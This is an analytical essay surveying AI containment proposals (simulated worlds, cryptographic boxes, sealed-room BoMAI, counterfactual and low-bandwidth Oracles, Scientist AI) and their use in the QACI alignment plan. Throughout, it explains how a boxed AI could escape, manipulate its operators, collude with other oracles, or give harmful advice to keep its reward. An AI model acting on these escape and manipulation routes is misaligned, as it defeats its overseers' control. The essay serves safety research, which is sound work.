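In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered an ambitious seal that he called "leakproof". People would create advanced AI inside a simulated world whose laws gave its inhabitants no way out. They would watch how the AI behaved and only then decide whether to give it access to the real world.

Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI that has no effect on people is no use to them, so they must at least observe it. Observation carries information out of the simulation and can change what the observers do, and they have the power to let the AI out. A superintelligence that understood human psychology could persuade an observer to release it by how it behaved, even if it never spoke to anyone.

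The seal would therefore have to block information in both directions. Chalmers recommended that people avoid talking to the AI, keep information about themselves away from it, and remove any quirks of the simulated world that hint at a designer. He still expected a superintelligence to get out if it wanted to, but thought the method could help in studying earlier and weaker systems. Simulation would also slow those systems down, because the computer running their world would limit how fast they could think.

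QACI can't block information on the way in, because its AI has to work out what a particular person would write. The operators supply data such as a copy of Wikipedia to help. An AI that knew nothing about people would be easier to contain, but it couldn't estimate its goal.

### Running a program that nobody can read

Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) describes a seal that relies on homomorphic encryption instead of physical barriers. This kind of encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting them.

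A simple version works for addition. Suppose the owner of two numbers, 3 and 4, wants a stranger to add them without learning either one. Both people use only the digits 0 to 9, starting again at 0 after 9, and the owner disguises each number by adding a secret random digit. With secret digits 6 and 8, the 3 becomes 9 and the 4 becomes 2. The stranger adds 9 and 2 and returns 1. The owner subtracts 6 and 8 and gets 7. The stranger has seen only random digits. Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* describes a "fully homomorphic" scheme, which lets a worker without the key carry out any calculation on the encrypted data.

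Christiano's box has four steps:

1. The operators encrypt the AI's program and run it in encrypted form.
2. The AI writes a second program as its answer, which is also encrypted.
3. The operators destroy the AI. They test whether the second program is safe, still under encryption, and decrypt one bit: pass or fail.
4. If the program passes, they run it under encryption and decrypt only its output.

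The processor still gives off heat and radio waves. But if these depended detectably on what the AI was doing, somebody could use them to tell an encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption. Christiano's main worry about side channels was that the machine using the secret key might leak it through radiation. He suggested handling the key on a quantum computer, or "shredding" it so that an AI would have to interact with the pieces to recover it.

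Homomorphic encryption is slow, and its security depends on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* (2026) recommends secure multi-party computation, a method from the 1980s that shares the program among at least three computers. Each secret number becomes the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each computer receives one other point on the line. A single point is compatible with every possible height, but two points determine the line. The computers can add two secrets by adding their points, and can multiply them after exchanging further messages. In a test on the Game of Life, each step took about three times as long as usual, and the slowdown stays at a constant factor for longer programs.

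None of these computers could learn the secret on its own, even with unlimited computing power, as long as they all follow the rules and their messages stay private. The post argues that a dangerous program therefore can't make one of the computers blow up, because the explosion would reveal something about the program. However, two of the computers together hold enough to reconstruct everything, so the argument doesn't rule out an effect that depends on both. The operators would still need some physical separation.

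Neither method protects people from what they choose to decrypt. A commenter on Christiano's post thought it very unlikely that anyone could verify a program from a hostile superintelligence before they could build a safe AI directly. The reply was that the superintelligence could write the proof of safety itself, although formally stating what the proof must show might be as hard as the original problem. Christiano accepted that a safety test is probably very hard to devise, but said the box could still be useful for problems with one correct answer that a machine can check.

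QACI's command isn't an answer of that kind. The operators would have to decrypt it and run it without testing it first. They also couldn't monitor the AI's reasoning while it worked, since they would have to decrypt the reasoning to read it.

### An AI that cares only about events before a deadline

Designers could also try to give the AI no reason to escape. In Armstrong's *Simpler, cruder, virtual world AIs*, people physically confine an AI until a time T, and its goal covers only events before T. They switch it off at T, then read its output. Manipulating the readers can't help the AI, because they see the output only after the period it cares about.

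This means people can't look at its work early. What they saw might lead them to intervene before T, which would give the AI a reason to influence them.

Armstrong adds that the design fails if its assumptions are even slightly wrong. Suppose the AI gives a tiny weight ε to what happens after T. An honest output and a manipulative one both earn 0.9 before T, but the manipulative one earns a further ε by getting people to do something later. The AI prefers the manipulative output even if ε is one in a billion. If manipulation reduced the AI's reward before T by 0.01, the AI would prefer it only if ε were greater than 0.01. Armstrong therefore suggests adding other measures, such as a smaller output or a reward the AI would have to give up to work out a manipulation.

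Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual Oracle* uses a similar idea. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, a machine hides the Oracle's answer from everyone and later scores it against what happened. Otherwise, people read the answer, but the Oracle gets a reward of 0 whatever it says. It therefore gives the answer that would be right if nobody read it.

The experiment used a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a prediction affected the result: a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the public saw a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. The hidden predictions were safe from this kind of manipulation, but they described a world in which the public saw no prediction.

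QACI couldn't use the counterfactual Oracle's method, because the machine would have to score the command and no machine can compute QACI's formula. Armstrong's deadline doesn't suit QACI either. The first AI halts after choosing its command, but the user will presumably score commands by what they do to the world afterwards, so to choose well the AI has to plan for the period that Armstrong's AI would ignore.

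### A theorem about a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proves a result about Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an AI with a deadline of this sort. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and BoMAI gets 0 for any steps that remain.

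BoMAI tries to maximise only its reward for the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until all the rewards for that episode are final. Gaining power outside the room therefore can't increase its reward.

The proposed room is a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between them and a metal cage that blocks radio waves. If air gets into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues argue that engineers could keep the information that escapes during an episode below any chosen number of bits, provided they have listed every way information can travel. A commenter on an early version of the design wouldn't trust it with a superintelligence, because there might be a channel nobody knows about.

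Even a perfectly sealed room wouldn't be enough, because BoMAI has to learn a model of its world and could learn a wrong one. In one such model, its reward is whatever number a memory cell holds later, after the operator has left and somebody has tampered with the computer. If nobody has ever tampered with it, this model fits the evidence as well as the correct one does, and it gives BoMAI an incentive to influence people outside the room.

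Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising theories for the memory they use. A theory that needs ℓ cells of memory to predict what happens during an episode gets a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A theory about the room alone doesn't have to simulate the rest of the world until the episode ends, so it should need fewer cells. If the dangerous theory needs 20 more, setting β to 0.5 cuts its relative weight to about one in a million, and setting β to 0.1 cuts it to one in 10^20.

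They call a theory *benign* if the reward it predicts doesn't depend on anything outside the room that BoMAI's actions during the episode caused. Their safety theorem is

lim P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI's leading theory is always benign) = 1, as β approaches 0.

A separate theorem shows that BoMAI's expected reward is eventually at least as high as that of a human mentor, who chooses BoMAI's actions in some episodes so that it can learn.

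Besides an untampered computer, the safety theorem depends on two main assumptions. One is that the true description of the world is among the theories BoMAI considers. To meet it, BoMAI would have to consider so many theories that nobody could actually run it. The other is that any sufficiently accurate theory that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.

Cohen and colleagues compared successful neural networks on ten simulated control tasks to see whether larger environments need more memory. The network for a task with two variables was 20 units wide, and the network for one with 24 variables was 1,600. But another task with 24 variables needed only 400, so the number of variables is not the only factor. They present this as a sign that people can test the assumption, and don't claim to have settled it.

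The theorem also gives no limit on how long BoMAI might take to become safe. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) still gives only informal arguments about the period before then. Those arguments are plausible, since BoMAI should learn, well before it understands the outside world, that an open door ends its rewards. But QACI's outer AI acts only once, so a guarantee that begins after an unknown number of episodes doesn't help it.

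### The objections that won prizes

Michael Cohen's post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) presented an earlier version of the theorem that penalised theories for running slowly rather than for using memory.

Christiano won $90 for showing that this penalty could have almost no effect. The penalty applied to the running time of a theory but not to the program that wrote the theory out. That program could work out the predictions in advance and store them in a table, where they could be looked up quickly. Christiano estimated that the penalty would make no difference until the number of episodes exceeded the Busy Beaver function of about 10^12. Cohen agreed that this was worse than he had realised.

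Wei Dai won the largest prize, $120, for an argument about hostile hypotheses. Simulating quantum physics exactly may take an ordinary computer exponentially long. BoMAI's leading theory might instead describe an alien superintelligence that invents shortcuts for predicting the operator, and eventually uses its position to make BoMAI print something that manipulates the operator. Cohen replied that the aliens would always be slower than the shortcut they had found, so the penalty should favour the shortcut on its own. Wei Dai answered that the shortcut might take more bits to describe than the aliens would.

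Cohen has since replaced the time penalty with the memory penalty, so neither objection applies in its original form. The new theorem still allows a hostile theory to rank first for any finite number of episodes.

Other objections don't depend on how BoMAI weighs its theories. Christiano won a smaller prize for pointing out that BoMAI would give answers that look good to a person but may not be good. Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI has an incentive to say no, because an operator who leaves for hospital ends the episode.

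Wei Dai also worried that BoMAI might earn high rewards by convincing the operator of a persuasive but harmful view of the world, which the operator would then spread outside. Cohen thought this was unlikely to cause a catastrophe unless something was aiming for one. Any resulting disaster would not count as a leak, because BoMAI would have selected the view only for its effect in the room.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that operators who receive bad advice try again. If a proposal fails, the operators return to BoMAI knowing more, and can ask it for the strongest argument against its next proposal. This works only if the first piece of bad advice doesn't prevent them from returning.

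### One bit or a million

The size of the output limits how much an adversary can choose. A yes-or-no answer lets the adversary choose one bit, while a program of about 125 kilobytes lets it choose up to a million.

| | One-bit answer | Program of a million bits |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outputs | 2 | About 10^301,030 |
| Can people examine every possibility beforehand? | Yes | No |
| What an adversary can select | The worse of two known options | Any program that passes the checks |

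Checking the program does little to limit the adversary's choice. A test that rejects all but one in 10^24 of the possible programs removes about 80 bits of choice and leaves about 999,920. To leave only one bit, the test would have to reject all but two programs, and people who could write such a test would already know almost exactly which program they wanted.

But even a one-bit answer can be unsafe. In the earlier example, choosing between commands A and B takes only one bit, yet B gives the agent every computer it can reach. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth Oracle* therefore chooses from a list of answers that people already believe to be safe. A small output keeps the list short enough for people to examine in full.

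Short answers can also add up to a long one. Suppose people consider any 5-bit message safe, but they have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. They might ask one Oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the two Oracles could cooperate to make the combined answer dangerous, unless people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

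Christiano had hoped to get long answers safely through his one-bit filter. He imagined putting each question to a new AI, and the filter would report only whether that AI had supplied a valid solution of the requested form. Suppose the valid solutions are 011, 101 and 110. Honest AIs would find one that starts with 0, none that starts with 00, and none that starts with 010. The questioner would end up with 011, the first in numerical order, whatever the AIs wanted.

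No AI can fake a success, because the filter accepts only valid solutions. But if the first AI withholds its solution, the search moves on to solutions starting with 1 and arrives at 101. Christiano planned to punish every AI that failed to supply a solution, which he expected to keep them honest. Commenters replied that the AIs might each predict what the others would do and, without communicating, accept punishment as part of a joint plan. Christiano later added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all."

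### QACI's single command

A seal that met Leake's requirement would stop the AI from seizing more computers while it was still choosing its command. But the operators can't make that command both small enough to examine and powerful enough for the plan. An AI that could only choose from the operators' short list of harmless commands couldn't design and launch a better AI, as Leake expects it to. If the operators let it write the new AI's program, the output could easily exceed a million bits. Limiting the command's length wouldn't be enough either, because a few words can start a very large program already on the computer.

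Leake relies on the AI's goal to make the output safe. The AI is supposed to care only about its command's score, and to value that more than using the command to take over the world. This is reasonable if the score reflects what the user wanted. But if a hostile world or the winner of a careless search determined the score, the AI can serve the aims behind that score just by printing the highest-scoring command it can find. It doesn't need to break the seal, and the successor it launches will start outside the seal.

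## Deciding which computations the hypothetical researchers may run

Sealing the counterfactual cannot make the outer AI's command good if the returned value is bad, and that value depends partly on what the hypothetical researchers choose to run. When a commenter told Leake that being careful about this seemed a big part of having "solved alignment", Leake offered three precautions. The researchers could choose never to run computations that need a lot of computing power, wait to run them until they had proofs that the computations were safe, or wait until they had built, very slowly and carefully, a corrigible AI, meaning one that accepts correction and shutdown by its overseers.

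### Never running anything large

Taken literally, this rule would forbid QACI's own recursive calls. When the user saves an expression that refers to their answer to another question, evaluating it requires computing a week in the history of a whole world, which takes far more computation than most searches. The rule therefore needs an exception for these calls. That exception assumes the week is safe to compute, though somebody could launch a hostile AI during it.

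With the exception in place, the researchers cannot run brute-force searches, simulated Earths or anything else that needs the mathematical oracle. They still have an ordinary computer, their notes, and as many weeks as they want. At one call per week, a thousand years of work would take about 52,000 calls.

An ordinary computer can search blindly through only very short programs. Suppose it performs 10^14 operations a second and needs a million operations to test one program. In a week it could test every program up to 44 bits long, which is less than six bytes. An agent that can model its surroundings is very unlikely to fit. But programmers rarely search blindly. Machine learning improves a program in small steps, guided by its score, and it has produced capable agents with computing power that people actually have. The user could also download one. A program that needs little computing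 may still be unsafe, so the rule would have to cover what programs do as well as how much computing they need.

Leake relies on the user to follow the rule. The operators could instead build the rule into EvalMath, which would return nothing for any expression that needed more than, say, 10^20 steps outside its recursive calls. This would stop careless users from exceeding the limit, but it would also stop careful users from exceeding it to run a program they had good reason to trust.

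### Proving a program safe

Rice's theorem seems to make proof hopeless. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

The theorem builds on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will eventually stop. Somebody could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs forever if the result is "stops" and stops if the result is "runs forever". The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no such checker can exist.

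Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply this to safety. For any program T, they write a second program that runs T and then harms people, so it does harm only if T stops. A checker that recognised every harmful program could therefore tell whether any given T stops, which is impossible. They conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence with certainty, because it could run any program.

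The researchers don't need a checker that is right about every program, though. They can run only the programs they have proved safe and refuse all the others, including many harmless ones that they can't prove safe. For example, it is easy to prove that a two-line program that prints 1 and repeats will print only 1s forever, even though watching an arbitrary program run can't establish that it will do so.

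Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but they think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless against epidemics or poverty. That may be true of a machine that has to respond to the whole world, but the hypothetical researchers can choose which programs to write and have plenty of time to make them verifiable. Alfonseca and colleagues also mention about 40 tiny programs, for an idealised computer with five working states, that people believed, but hadn't proved, would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every such case with a computer-checked proof, using some methods it devised for a single program.

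AI systems in 2026 produce computer-checked proofs of major theorems, so finding proofs may no longer be the main obstacle. A proof search is also one of the few enormous computations the researchers could reasonably run early, as long as they use only the fact that a proof exists. Hubinger and colleagues expect any system for verifying an AI's output to have weaknesses, especially if a person ever looks at that output.

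Writing down what the proof should establish may be harder. A proof checker can verify the proof, but not whether the statement it proves means what people intended. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid this difficulty by giving their imaginary programming language an explicit command for harming humans. They also treat T as harmless while it runs, because it has no contact with the outside world. But in a formal specification, a program with no such contact can still do harm through its output.

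| What the researchers prove about a program | What this rules out | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| It stops within 10^50 steps | An endless run | Its output could be anything |
| Its output is the only one that can pass a given test | Any choice between outputs | The test has to ask for the right thing |
| It contains no optimiser with aims of its own | An inner optimiser | Nobody has an agreed formal definition of one |
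| Its output will not lead the outer AI to do serious harm | Leaks, and many other disasters | The proof needs a definition of harm and a model of the outer AI and its world |

If only one output can pass the test, an inner optimiser can't choose between outputs. The researchers could therefore ask for the prime factors of an enormous number, in ascending order, whatever kind of program finds them. They couldn't safely ask for a good scoring function, because many different functions would pass any test they know how to write. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that people don't know how to formally verify most of what they would want from powerful AI.

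### Building a corrigible AI first

Leake describes this AI as "dath-ilan-style". Dath ilan is Yudkowsky's fictional civilisation, which handles dangerous technology with much more patience and coordination than Earth does. The hypothetical researchers could work at that pace with little downside, since nobody in the real world has to wait while their weeks pass.

The bigger drawback is that the researchers would have to solve corrigibility inside the counterfactual. Leake gave the outer AI a narrow goal partly because full alignment, which slow work on corrigibility would produce, looks harder. The researchers would therefore face the harder problem that QACI lets its designers avoid in the real world.

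Developing a corrigible AI inside QACI would also be awkward. The work would presumably involve building early versions, watching them and correcting their faults. The user can do this for a week on an ordinary computer, but then the week restarts and only the notes and files remain. If the user instead saves an expression that runs the AI for a simulated century, nobody can interrupt it, whereas the person in Christiano's proposal could stop a program halfway through. The AI's willingness to accept correction is little use without an overseer. The user could write simulated overseers into the expression, but would then have to trust a very large simulation of people.

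### Ten thousand calls

The researchers must keep to whichever precaution they adopt through a great many calls. If each call has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 calls is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Hubinger and colleagues similarly warn that if each run of a predictor has an independent probability p of producing a hostile AI's answer, people can make only about 1/p runs before they should expect to get one.

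Cross-checks can greatly reduce this risk. Suppose the user asks for every piece of work three times, and the next version of the user goes with the majority. A step then fails only if at least two of the three calls fail, which happens about three times in 100 million. Over 10,000 steps, the chance of any failure falls to 0.03%. Leake has suggested asking as many as 1,000 slightly different versions of each question, perhaps with a neural network to discard missing or garbled answers.

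These figures assume that the calls fail independently. But every version of the user would share a blind spot about a certain kind of dangerous program, or a tendency to panic. Slightly changing the question may not help if the mistake comes from the user's education or values.

Majority votes are also poor protection against an attack, because one hostile answer might corrupt everyone who reads it. A commenter on QACI imagined an AI that takes over the computer in one interval and writes an answer asking for as many paperclips as possible. Leake wondered about having a network of users check one another, but thought it probably wouldn't help because the AI could hack them too. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about majority votes among predictions, which work only if no single hostile prediction would be catastrophic.

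ARC's 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge* proposes a stricter rule for a related task. It recommends training several different systems to report whether anyone has tampered with a set of sensors, and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. The researchers could similarly run a program only if every reviewer approved it. If five reviewers each had an independent one-in-ten chance of missing a flaw, all five would miss it once in 100,000 cases. If each also rejected one safe program in ten, only 59% of safe programs would get through, but people with unlimited time can accept that.

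The reviewers would need to differ from one another, so five colleagues would be better than five versions of one person. A commenter thought QACI was more likely to work if the interval contained the whole alignment community for six months rather than one person for a few hours, but warned that this would make other problems worse. For example, a longer interval gives outsiders more time to launch something.

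### People in a protected future

The designers could also choose a counterfactual in which nobody has an unlimited computer to misuse. ARC's report, which is mainly about how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, contains a version of this idea. In its central example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a picture of it, an AI trained on human judgements might report what a person watching the camera would believe, even though it knows the diamond is gone.

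Even if researchers solved this problem and had an AI that answered honestly, they couldn't just ask it how good an action's consequences would be. ARC hopes for honest answers only to fairly narrow, unambiguous questions, and judging the distant future could depend on facts that people can't understand from such answers.

The 2021 report therefore uses the newer of the two definitions that Christiano compared, not his 2012 one. Under the newer definition, people protected by the AI say what they want their own future to look like. Today's person passes the decision to someone the AI is protecting in a possible future, who can pass it on again. If the AI couldn't give people what they asked for in one possible future, perhaps because it had gathered too few resources, it would favour a different future.

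In this version, writing down an expression for the output of a vast search isn't enough to make the search part of the goal, because the people in the chain live in something close to the real world and use its computers. Christiano does allow them to hand the decision to a digital process that makes predictions about hypothetical humans. Someone would then have to decide what those humans may run, but the people in the chain can wait to hand over the decision until they understand the danger.

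The design also needs an AI that answers honestly and can protect people for as long as the chain lasts. The report offers little hope, without further research, of getting honest answers from a model that has learned to be an optimiser during training. An inner optimiser is therefore still a problem, although it could now distort the predictions about people instead of entering through a program they chose to run.

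### A predicted world without powerful AI

Hubinger and colleagues would ask a predictor what human researchers would write in some useful situation, rather than give the AI a goal of this kind. They would then read the prediction and decide for themselves what to do. As with a request for research from 2050, the predictor may conclude that an AI wrote the text. An exceptionally strong game of chess from 1990 was almost certainly played by people, whereas one from 2022 was almost certainly played by a machine. Likewise, the better the research people ask for, the more likely the predictor is to attribute it to an AI, which might be hostile.

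One proposal is to ask the predictor about worlds where powerful AI is unlikely. A disaster might have destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or a nuclear war might have set civilisation back but left enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. These events don't have to be desirable. But people can only tell the predictor which observations to assume, such as news reports of the disaster, and a hostile AI could fake those reports.

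Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to a hidden superintelligence already existing and faking the reports. If a real disaster has a probability of one in 100, there is about a 9% chance that the hidden AI faked the reports. If the disaster has a probability of one in 100,000, that chance rises to about 99%. People can therefore make the imagined world safer only up to a point, the same limit as in anthropic capture. Asking about the past helps because a hidden superintelligence was less likely then, but it limits what people can ask for.

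QACI avoids part of this problem. Its formula replaces the random file with a question and is supposed to leave the rest of the world unchanged, so it doesn't have to infer the most likely explanation for a readable file. Hubinger and colleagues advise against feeding one prediction into the next, and prefer many short, separate runs. A year's research that appears overnight is even less likely than the same research after a year's work, so the prediction will rest on a stranger explanation. QACI relies on passing research from one week to the next, and it can do so only if the formula really does change nothing except the file.

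### A predictor that gains nothing from its answers

The hypothetical researchers might want a powerful predictor of their own, and recent work on "Scientist AI" offers a possible design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals and very few ways to act, though according to the paper, agent-like behaviour could still arise in subtle ways.

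*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train such a predictor. The training data distinguish facts from claims that somebody made. For example, they record "The panel said that this action is wrong" as a fact about what the panel said, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the action is wrong. Training rewards the predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, and never for what happens after people use its predictions.

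This would help with the earlier search for an ethical judge, in which an agent won by copying the panel's mistakes. A predictor trained this way could correctly predict the panel's mistakes without treating them as true. But Bengio and colleagues don't promise that it would converge on moral truth. Their argument for accuracy covers only claims that are definitely true or false, and people disagree about whether moral claims are.

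Their safety theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they fit the training data. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training favours some over others. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because they consider only harms that would require many coordinated errors, or very large ones. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful consequences. Both expectations rest on arguments about how training is likely to behave, and nobody has measured R or C for a powerful system.

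The theorem also measures safety against what an ideal reasoner would believe, given the same data and starting assumptions. Bengio and colleagues leave aside the possibility that someone has engineered those assumptions or data to steer the predictor. Hostile hypotheses raise a similar problem even if the designers are honest. If agents in simple worlds dominate the starting assumptions, an accurate predictor would reproduce the beliefs those agents wanted it to have.

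Scientist AI is therefore a better candidate for an early large computation than the winner of an unrestricted search, but the researchers would still need other safeguards. *AI Safety* (2026) gives Scientist AI the limited role of estimating the risks of actions that other systems propose, such as installing a software patch, with independent checks and operational controls still in place.

### Has the problem only been moved?

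Many critics would say that none of this avoids the original problem, because the researchers have to know what "safe" means to prove a program safe, and have to solve a central problem of alignment to build a corrigible AI. In 2012, a critic compared Christiano's proposal to fixing global warming by first building a city on the moon whose inhabitants would work on the problem. A commenter on QACI argued that people who knew how to give a superintelligence an exact goal would probably have made progress on corrigibility by then, and would have better options. Hubinger and colleagues similarly asked, about their own approach, why people with a good idea of how to build a safe superhuman AI would ask a predictor about a world in which somebody had built one, instead of building it themselves.

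They answer that the imagined world can have advantages the real one lacks, such as better coordination and more thorough testing. Leake's case for QACI depends on a similar advantage. In the real world, a laboratory that refuses to run large computations may lose to one that runs them. Inside the counterfactual, the user can refuse for a thousand years of working weeks without falling behind. To refuse, the user only has to recognise that they don't yet know how to control a powerful optimiser, which is much easier than knowing how to control one.

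This seems a good reply to the commenter who said that being careful is a big part of having solved alignment. The commenter is right about the proofs and the corrigible AI, but people can abstain from large computations without having solved anything. However, the researchers would still have to avoid accidents for a very long time. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per call, 52,000 unchecked calls would almost certainly include a failure. Their restraint would also do nothing about hostile worlds in the prior.

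Abstaining also becomes difficult at the end, when the researchers have to return a scoring function. A function that simulated the consequences of every command would be a huge computation full of other people and their programs. The researchers could instead define a command's score as the rating that a later version of the user would give after studying it for a week. They would then need only recursive calls and would never have to run a search. The outer AI would search all possible commands for the one that the user would rate highest.

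The alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks this kind of design is a mistake from the start. He compares a child who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard with a child who wants to work hard. The first child gains by fooling his mother, and the better he understands her, the more ways he will find to do it. The second child has no reason to fool her. In Turner's view, an AI that tries to maximise somebody's evaluation of its plans is like the first child, even if that person is wise, idealised or hypothetical. He applies this objection to forms of indirect normativity that direct an AI to maximise an idealised judge's ratings.

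Turner's argument is especially strong when the AI has many options. There are about 10^301 possible commands of 1,000 bits. If the user would badly overrate only one in 10^200 of them, the AI could still find about 10^101 mistakes, and it will choose one of these if the user would rate it above every good command. Turner is about 95% confident that people won't train an evaluator that can withstand an AI as capable as the one it is judging. The hypothetical researchers have much more time than any real evaluator, but they would have to make their function reliable for every command the AI might consider. Armstrong's marketing worlds show the same weakness in people who inspect possible futures.

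Turner would rather make an AI care directly about the thing people want. He admits that such an AI could still make terrible mistakes, just as the second child might ask a friend to perform brain surgery on him to make him more hard-working. But the child wouldn't be searching for plans that fool his own judgement. One reader replied that an AI sometimes has to plan by maximising a learned evaluation, because it has no existing behaviour to copy and no reliable measure of success to practise against. Turner's alternative also depends on somebody working out how to give an AI the right values, which indirect normativity was meant to make unnecessary.

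Turner makes an exception that could help QACI. He doesn't object to an AI that works out which program a group of wise designers would recommend, runs it and shuts itself off. The researchers could aim for this by returning a function that gives 1 to a single command they wrote themselves and 0 to every other command. The outer AI would then gain nothing by looking for commands that fool the researchers.

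But the AI would have to guess the command exactly. Suppose it can narrow the possibilities down to 1,000 equally likely commands. Even if the real user's answer has 99% of the weight in the formula, each of these commands has an expected score of only about 0.001. If a hostile world has the remaining 1% and gives a score of 1 to a command that the AI can easily predict, that command has an expected score of 0.01, so the AI would choose it. The researchers could make their choice easier to guess by accepting a wider range of commands, but they would then have to be sure that every command in that range was safe.
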